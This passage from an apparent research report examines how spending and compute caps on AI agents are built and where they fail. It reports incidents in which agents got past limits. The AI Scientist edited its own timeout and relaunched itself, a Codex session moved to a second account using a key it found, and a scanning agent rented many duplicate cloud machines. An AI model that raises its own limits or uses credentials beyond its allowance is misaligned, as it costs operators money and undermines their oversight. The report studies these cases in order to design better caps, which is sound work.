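where *k* is the largest number of calls that run at once and *m* is the most that one call can cost. An agent that makes one call at a time can therefore overshoot by nearly $0.40 in this example. If the cap is small, even that is a lot. In a test reported by Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, a one-cent ceiling stopped two runs only after their estimated costs had reached $0.48 and $0.40. A billing system that receives its figures late adds to the overshoot. At $2 a minute, a delay of ten minutes adds another $20.

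Reservation prevents the overshoot but leaves part of the budget unused. If the calls in the example turn out to cost $0.10 each, a harness that reserves $0.40 every time can complete only seven of them, because the remaining $0.30 is too little for another reservation. Counting the cost after each call would have allowed ten calls, one at a time, for exactly $1.

Khan measured both effects. In one experiment, three sub-agents shared a budget of $0.0006, and each call cost $0.00023. Each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded, so they spent $0.00069 and exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Khan then had the program reserve $0.00031 before each call and used a lock to let only one sub-agent check and reserve at a time. This eliminated the overshoot, but only one sub-agent got to make its call, because the program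 turned the other two away. If it had made them wait, the budget would have had room for a second call once the first had finished. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it causes trouble in practice.

In a live test with a cap of $0.05, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending $0.0404. It refused them because it reserved roughly a cent for each call, about 5.6 times the actual cost, and less than a cent was left. Counting each prompt's tokens exactly brings reservations close to the actual cost but adds one to two seconds per call.

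A reservation is only safe if it covers the worst case. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute and per day. It deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output length when a request starts, then corrects the figure when the request ends. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and a 1,000-token reply, on a model that counts each output token as five. If the customer sets the maximum output to 32,000, Bedrock first deducts 36,000 tokens and then settles at 9,000. With a maximum of 1,250, it first deducts 5,250 and still settles at 9,000. The 5,250 deduction is too small because it counts each possible output token once, while the final figure counts each one five times. The worst case would have been 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250. This does little harm, since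 the quota manages load and customers pay only for the tokens they use. A spending cap with the same mismatch would let agents overspend.

Khan warns of a similar problem with reasoning models, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the maximum output length doesn't limit. The reservation then has no firm upper bound. This doesn't happen with Anthropic's models, whose maximum includes thinking tokens.

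### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum, a blockchain whose many computers all run the same programs, meters computation much more finely, pricing every instruction in a unit called gas. Under the long-standing price list, an addition costs 3 gas, a multiplication 5, and writing to an empty slot of permanent storage at least 20,000. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, and the network charges for the whole limit before the program runs.

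The machine then deducts the gas for each instruction before executing it. If too little gas remains for the next instruction, execution halts. The network undoes the program's changes but keeps the payment, because its computers have already done the work. If the program finishes early, the network refunds the unused gas to the sender. An allowance of 30,000 gas covers at most 10,000 additions, so even a program that would loop forever eventually stops.

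Gas thus combines a reservation for the whole transaction with a check before every step. A language model provider can do something similar, because each token is a small step with a known price and the provider can count tokens as the model produces them. Anthropic counts them this way for its per-minute output limits, and AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a Bedrock service that cuts off a reply partway through when the output quota runs out. A harness on the customer's side generally receives the total only when the call returns, as Ye and Tan (2026) note in *Agent Contracts*, although some providers now send running counts. The harness can still limit the cost of a call in advance by setting a maximum output length.

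Gas covers everything a program does because the program can't act outside the network, for example by opening a web page or renting a server. If it needs outside data, someone has to submit that data in a transaction and pay the gas for it. By contrast, an agent with an internet connection can start work on machines its meter isn't connected to. It can also send emails and make purchases, which the meter can't undo when the budget runs out.

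### What each meter leaves out

Suppose an agent writes a short program and runs it in a container on its own machine, sends a larger job to a cluster, gives a subtask to a second agent and pays a service to transcribe recordings. The table shows which meters would register each part in a typical setup.

| Work | Harness's token counter | Operating system on the agent's machine | Cluster scheduler | Model provider's spending limit |
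|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reasoning | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The program in the container | Only the text that the model writes and reads | Yes | No | Only that text |
| The job on the cluster | Only the text that the model writes and reads | No | Yes | Only that text |
| The second agent's reasoning | Only if both agents share a counter | No | No | Yes, if it uses the same account |
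| The transcription | No | Only the small program that sends the request | No | No |

No column covers all five kinds of work, and none of these meters records the price of the transcription. Even a very expensive request to another company would barely count toward a limit on processor time, because a program uses hardly any while it waits for a reply.

Several partial meters can together limit all of an agent's compute if its environment is simple enough. In Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment, the programs that agents built almost never used tokens when they ran, so the token cap didn't limit them. But each agent had one GPU, eight processor cores and ten hours, which limited its local work to 10 GPU-hours and 80 core-hours, whatever programs it wrote. The remaining gap was the internet connection, where a proxy logged all traffic and blocked certain sites.

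A cap may also leave out part of the resource it limits. Anthropic's limits on input tokens per minute generally don't count tokens that the server reads from a cache of earlier work. A customer with a limit of two million tokens can therefore process ten million a minute if 80% of the input comes from the cache. Anthropic also warns that a spending limit on an organization's default workspace might not count or stop some usage there, such as sessions of its hosted agents, though the limit for the whole organization does cover that usage.

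### One budget for sub-agents and services

To close such gaps, a designer can try to put all of a task's work under one budget. Ye and Tan proposed a scheme for this in January 2026. Each agent gets a contract that specifies its input, output, permitted tools, resource budgets, time limit, criteria for success and conditions for stopping. An agent can issue contracts to sub-agents, but only out of its own budget. The scheme's conservation rule is

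Σⱼ *c*(*j*, *r*) ≤ *B*(*r*) for every resource *r*,

where *c*(*j*, *r*) is the amount of resource *r* that agent *j* uses and *B*(*r*) is the budget for the whole task. Tokens, web searches, processor seconds and dollars each have their own budget, and running out of any one of them ends the contract.

The coordinating agent sets aside 10 to 15% of the token budget as a reserve and divides the rest among its sub-agents. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three sub-agents, each could get 30,000. If one finishes after using 20,000, its unused 10,000 go into the reserve, which then holds 20,000 for any sub-agent that needs more.

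Ye and Tan tested this with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer on 50 topics and found no violations of the rule. However, they checked whether the allowances added up to no more than the total, and an agent can use more than its allowance. In one trial, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software counted each call afterwards. If the other two agents had used the remaining 60,000 of a 100,000-token budget, the total would have been 116,000. The rule holds for allowances by simple arithmetic, but to limit actual use, the software must make every agent reserve the tokens for a call before making it.

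Khan's software also guards against a program handing the same budget to two sub-agents. It is written in Rust, a programming language that can forbid a program from copying a value or using it twice. Splitting a budget uses up the original, so a program that tries to spend it again doesn't compile. This protects against programmers' careless mistakes but has no effect on code that calls the provider without going through the budget. A correctly locked counter also prevented overshoot in Khan's tests.

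*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies one budget to more kinds of work. The system sits between agents and their tools and counts model calls, tool calls, data read and written, processor time and memory. It charges each use to the agent responsible and to every agent above it in the chain. If a sub-agent's sub-agent uses ten seconds of processor time, the system deducts ten seconds from all three agents' balances. If a connection fails and nobody knows whether the work took place, the system charges the full amount reserved for the work unless it has a better measurement. It returns the reservation only if the work certainly never started. The system doesn't track money, though, and it counts a model call once even if the connection had to retry it, so a spending limit still needs a separate meter.

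An outside service can come under the same budget only if its calls pass through a component that can identify the task each call belongs to, determine the most it can cost, and refuse it. Refusal is the easiest condition to meet, since the component can hold the only credentials for the service. The maximum cost is harder to determine, because if a service sets its price after the work is done, the meter has no amount to reserve beforehand. Converting everything to dollars makes different services comparable, but the meter then depends on an up-to-date price list. The gateway in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, which caps what each developer in a company can spend, enforces the cap on its own estimate of the cost rather than the provider's bill. It also counts spending after each request, so a developer who passes the cap is blocked only from the next request onward.

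### Where to put a cap

How much leverage an agent has over a cap depends partly on where the cap is kept.

| Where the cap is kept | What an agent would need to change it | What the cap can cover |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Nothing, since the cap works only if the model complies | Whatever the model keeps track of |
| In a file the agent may edit | The file access it already has | Whatever the harness counts |
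| In a separate process that the agent doesn't control | Administrator rights on the machine | Work that the process runs or passes on |
| In another account | Administrative credentials for that account | Everything billed to the account, but nothing billed elsewhere |
| In hardware | Physical access or the hardware's management controls | The capacity of the machine, whatever it is used for |

Stating a limit in the prompt can help an agent plan, but Lamb and colleagues' experiments showed that training determines whether the agent keeps to it. Ye and Tan call such prompt limits soft enforcement and recommend combining them with an external monitor that halts the run. A cap stored in a file the agent can edit is also enforced from outside, but it protects more against accidents than against an agent that has a reason to run longer.

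A cap consists of a limit, a running count, and a mechanism that stops the work. An agent that could alter any one of these could undermine the cap, so a designer has to put all three out of its reach. Administrative rights matter too. Anthropic lets customers set some workspace limits through software, so keeping the cap in another account protects it only if the agent's credentials don't include permission to change those limits.

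Hardware limits are the hardest for an agent to change, but they give the designer the least precise control. A machine with eight cores can't supply more than 192 core-hours in a day, but its core count doesn't cap individual tasks or stop spending at a particular dollar amount. Some apparent hardware limits, such as a chip's maximum power draw, are settings that an administrator can change in software.

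The caps that are hardest for an agent to reach also tend to measure its spending least completely. Khan recommends the provider's own cap to customers who use a single provider, because no code on the customer's side can bypass it. But that cap can't add up spending across several providers, and it usually can't separate one task's spending from another's within an account. A harness or gateway can do both, but it runs closer to the agent and counts only the calls that pass through it.

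A careful design would therefore use both a gateway in a separate process, which reserves the cost of every call against a budget such as $1 per task, and a monthly limit, such as $50, that the provider enforces on the account. If the gateway failed, the loss would be limited to what was left of the $50 plus the cost of calls already running. The agent would have credentials only for the gateway, so it could not make unmetered calls to a service the designer had forgotten. The agent's own programs would run in a control group on a machine with a fixed shutdown time, because neither the gateway nor the provider can count the processor time those programs use.

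## Records from tests and everyday use

Few agents in published cases worked under caps placed that carefully. In a well-known case from August 2024 with a much simpler setup, an agent running machine-learning experiments hit a time limit and tried to raise it.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes a research idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiments and writes a paper about the results. The system starts from a template, such as a short program that trains a small neural network. Aider, a coding assistant that uses a language model, edits this program for each experiment. If a run fails or takes too long, the surrounding software sends the error back to Aider to fix and allows up to four more attempts.

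When experiments ran past the time limit, the AI Scientist sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the program faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results by a team that includes two of the system's developers, describes one edit that raised the limit from two hours to four. The limit applied to each attempt separately, so the edit would have raised the maximum for an experiment with five attempts from 10 hours to 20. Neither account reports whether the new limit gave any run more time.

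Two other runs used far more resources than planned. In one, the system added a command that made the program launch itself again, and the copies multiplied until someone intervened. In the other, it saved a copy of the network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. A process limit and a disk quota would have contained both problems. Lu and colleagues concede that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", and they recommend running it in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage.

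### Whose code contained the limit

Sakana AI, the company that led the project, announced that the system had modified "its own code" to extend the timeout. This sounds as if the agent had rewritten the software that controlled it. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, treated the edit as a textbook example of an AI removing limits on its resources to reach an unrelated goal.

A reader who posts as nostalgebraist went through the released code and objected in a comment on that post. The system's job is to edit an experiment file, which a separate program, the harness, runs. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, which the system apparently cannot change. But Sakana AI's screenshot shows an edit to the experiment file. The timing code in the screenshot resembles code in the released templates, although none of those templates contains a time limit. Nostalgebraist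 therefore inferred that an earlier version had kept the limit in the experiment file.

The released prompts also don't mention the time limit or explain that some parts of the experiment file are off limits. If the earlier prompts were similar, the system changed one line in a file full of lines it was supposed to change. A reader's transcription of the screenshot supports this interpretation. After the harness reported a timeout as an error to fix, the model wrote that the run had timed out after 7,200 seconds (two hours) and openly proposed raising the limit or adding a way to handle timeouts.

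Nostalgebraist has a similar explanation for the program that restarted itself. According to the prompt, "we will run the command" after each change, and the change must use that command's format. The model may have taken this as an instruction to put the command into the program. The model's comment that the addition would start the next experiment automatically fits this explanation.

The objection is convincing about Sakana AI's wording but less certain about where the limit was, because the version in the screenshot isn't public. Dharna and colleagues don't settle the matter. They repeat that the system tried to modify its own code, but they describe the setting as a controlled sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with the minimal sandboxing in the original paper. Lu and colleagues did regard the limit as a constraint they had imposed, but there seems to be no sign that they had told the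 system so.

In designing compute caps, the location of the limit matters more than the model's reasons for changing it. Suppose an experiment needs three hours. If the only timer is in the experiment file, changing its limit from two hours to four lets the experiment finish. If the harness has its own two-hour timer, the run still ends after two hours despite the edit. The edit therefore gives the agent more computation, the resource at issue in the instrumental argument, only in the first arrangement. The experiment file was also a worse place for a limit than most files an agent can edit, because the agent's assignment was to edit it.

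### A subscription limit and a second account

A limit that an agent cannot change can also fail if the agent can move its work elsewhere. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes ten sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, analysing a large set of images and videos. One session used up the allowance in the user's ChatGPT subscription, then wrote scripts that sent the remaining work to OpenAI's API, which lets programs use the company's models and charges separately for each token. The scripts used an access key from a settings file in the session's working directory.

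The user's billing records for July 19 show 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. The account automatically recharged from the user's card three times. The bill for July came to $812.47, although the user had set a spending limit of $600 for the organization. Without the July 19 usage, the bill would have been about $359.

The $212 excess probably arose because the $600 setting was only an alert or worked from delayed spending figures. Requests still running when the limit was reached can't account for it. The average request cost about 24 cents, so roughly 900 would have had to be running at once.

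The agent didn't change the subscription limit, and the limit stopped the usage it covered. But the limit didn't cover the API, and the key gave the agent access to a second account. A gateway with the only credentials would have prevented this. The billing records support the amounts, but the description of what the agent did depends on the user's own investigation. The post also doesn't establish the agent's reasons. Programmers keep keys in such files so that the project's programs can use them, and an agent could easily treat the key as one of the tools for the job.

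Settings for sub-agents can have a similar gap. A configuration in another forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, lets Codex run at most two sub-agents at once and gives each a default model and reasoning effort. The main agent can override those defaults when it starts a sub-agent, so they guide cost but don't cap it. The limit of two is firmer, but it doesn't limit how many sub-agents run in total. If each task took ten minutes, two sub-agents at a time could complete 288 tasks in a day.

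### Machines rented for a network scan

In May 2026, an agent tried to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice, in order to scan it. Lan Tian, a participant in the network, recorded the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent introduced itself on the network's code-hosting site on May 9 and said its user had asked it to register. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

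Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, gives more detail but mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so its account is less reliable. According to Cross, the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Each time errors interrupted the setup, the agent deployed the whole set again, adding duplicate machines. These repeats caused most of the bill. There was no spending cap. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894.

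The agent did obtain computation that its model lacked. A language model's layers can't send packets across a network, and they would be a very slow substitute for 240 processors. But if most of the money paid for duplicates, most of the computation didn't help the scan. The AI Scientist's terabyte of saved networks was probably similar waste. A large bill is therefore weak evidence that an agent was trying to gather resources.

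Other participants in DN42 tried to stop the agent by feeding it tarpits, which are endless streams of useless text meant to fill a model's context window, one of its built-in limits. Cross reports that the agent kept running. Even a full context window would not have stopped the charges, because a cloud company bills for a rented machine until somebody shuts it down, whether or not the model that ordered it is still working.

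A billing alert would have come too late as well. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn that cloud billing data lags about a day behind an agent's spending. This agent spent an average of $272 an hour. At that rate, it would have passed a $50 threshold in 11 minutes, but an alert based on day-old data would have reached the operator after it had spent about $6,500. A rule that blocked the agent from starting more than one small machine would have worked immediately, because it doesn't depend on billing data.

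### A wallet that refilled itself

Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, interviewed Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio. Jenkins paid for coding sessions from a prepaid wallet, which he had set to charge another $1,000 to a card whenever it ran out. While out at dinner, he checked a usage dashboard and found that the weekend's session had cost $1,000.

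A prepaid balance is normally a hard cap, since the service stops when the money is gone. With automatic refilling, the $1,000 no longer capped spending and only set the size of each payment. The agent didn't have to do anything to get more, because its owner had already set up the billing system to supply it. Jenkins blamed much of the cost on the agent's mistakes and on long conversations that drifted off task. Changing the agent's permissions would not have prevented either problem.

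Many of Jenkins's employees do have limits and must ask for approval when they reach them. This cap works, but the interview covers it in a single sentence. Lichtenberg also mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months. An annual budget like that doesn't stop spending unless someone connects it to a meter that can refuse requests.

### Sorting the cases by cause

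| Case | What happened to the cap | What the agent gained |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, time limit | It was within the agent's reach | Possibly more time for its training programs |
| AI Scientist, restarts and saved networks | No effective cap existed | Extra processes and nearly a terabyte of storage |
| Codex session, subscription limit | It held, but its meter missed the API | More model calls through a second account |
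| DN42 scan | No cap existed, according to Cross | Rented machines, many of them duplicates |
| Jenkins's wallet | Automatic refilling removed it | More tokens from the same service |
| Maxio's employees | It held | Nothing further without approval |

Only in the first case did an agent try to change a cap's value. In the Codex session, the agent found a way around a cap that stayed in force, and in three of the other cases there was no effective limit on the resource that was overused. None of the agents altered its own neural network. The AI Scientist and the DN42 agent used outside machines for work their models couldn't do themselves, while the Codex agent and Jenkins's agent mainly got more model calls or tokens.

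The categories can overlap. The Codex case would also count as a cap within reach if the access key is considered part of the cap, since a subscription limit does little to restrict an agent that holds the key to another account. The $600 limit in the same case is harder to classify, because the bill doesn't show whether it was an alert, a late meter or something else.

Some cases can't be classified. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project with Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day. It is unclear from these figures whether the project had no cap, a very high one or one attached to a different account.

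### What case records can establish

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. The AI Scientist, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found a time limit in a file and tried to raise it, so an agent doesn't need the abilities of a 2026 model to do this. If the user's report of the Codex case is right, an agent that has used up one account's allowance can continue its work on another account without breaking into anything.

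Neither case gives a rate. For two of the AI Scientist's three research areas, Lu and colleagues list 412 ideas, of which 209 got through the experiments. They don't report how many runs hit the time limit, or how many of those led to an edit. Three edits would be a high rate for ten timeouts but a low one for 150.

Published cases also favour failures. Dharna and colleagues selected 26 anecdotes because the behaviour in them was surprising, so an experiment that stopped on time would not have qualified. Suppose 10,000 agents reach a cap, 9,990 of them stop, and five of the ten that don't are described on a forum. A reader of the forum would see five caps and five failures. Controlled experiments have less of this problem because researchers report every run, including those that a cap ended.

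Motive is even harder to determine. The AI Scientist could have made its edit because it planned to get more computing time, habitually raised timeouts or misunderstood the assignment, and the changed line would look the same in each case. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

Even first-hand accounts can misreport figures. The forum post *GPT-5.6* describes a Codex session that made thousands of calls without finishing. The user first reported 9.31 billion "billed tokens" and then withdrew that description. Of those tokens, 97.9% were earlier text that the system had reread from a cache, leaving about 196 million other tokens.

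Retelling adds errors, such as Cross's confusion about the DN42 operator. Two of the most dramatic stories of 2026 have weaker support than the cases above. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid calls while it kept trying to correct one faulty record. The story is third-hand, because Churchill took it from a news item about a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. Cross's *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* describes a coding agent that launched 826 child tasks, but that story is unconfirmed.

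To estimate how often agents get around caps, a company would have to log every run that reached one, including runs that stopped there. The log would need to show what the agent had permission to change, what instructions it had about the cap and what it did after reaching it.
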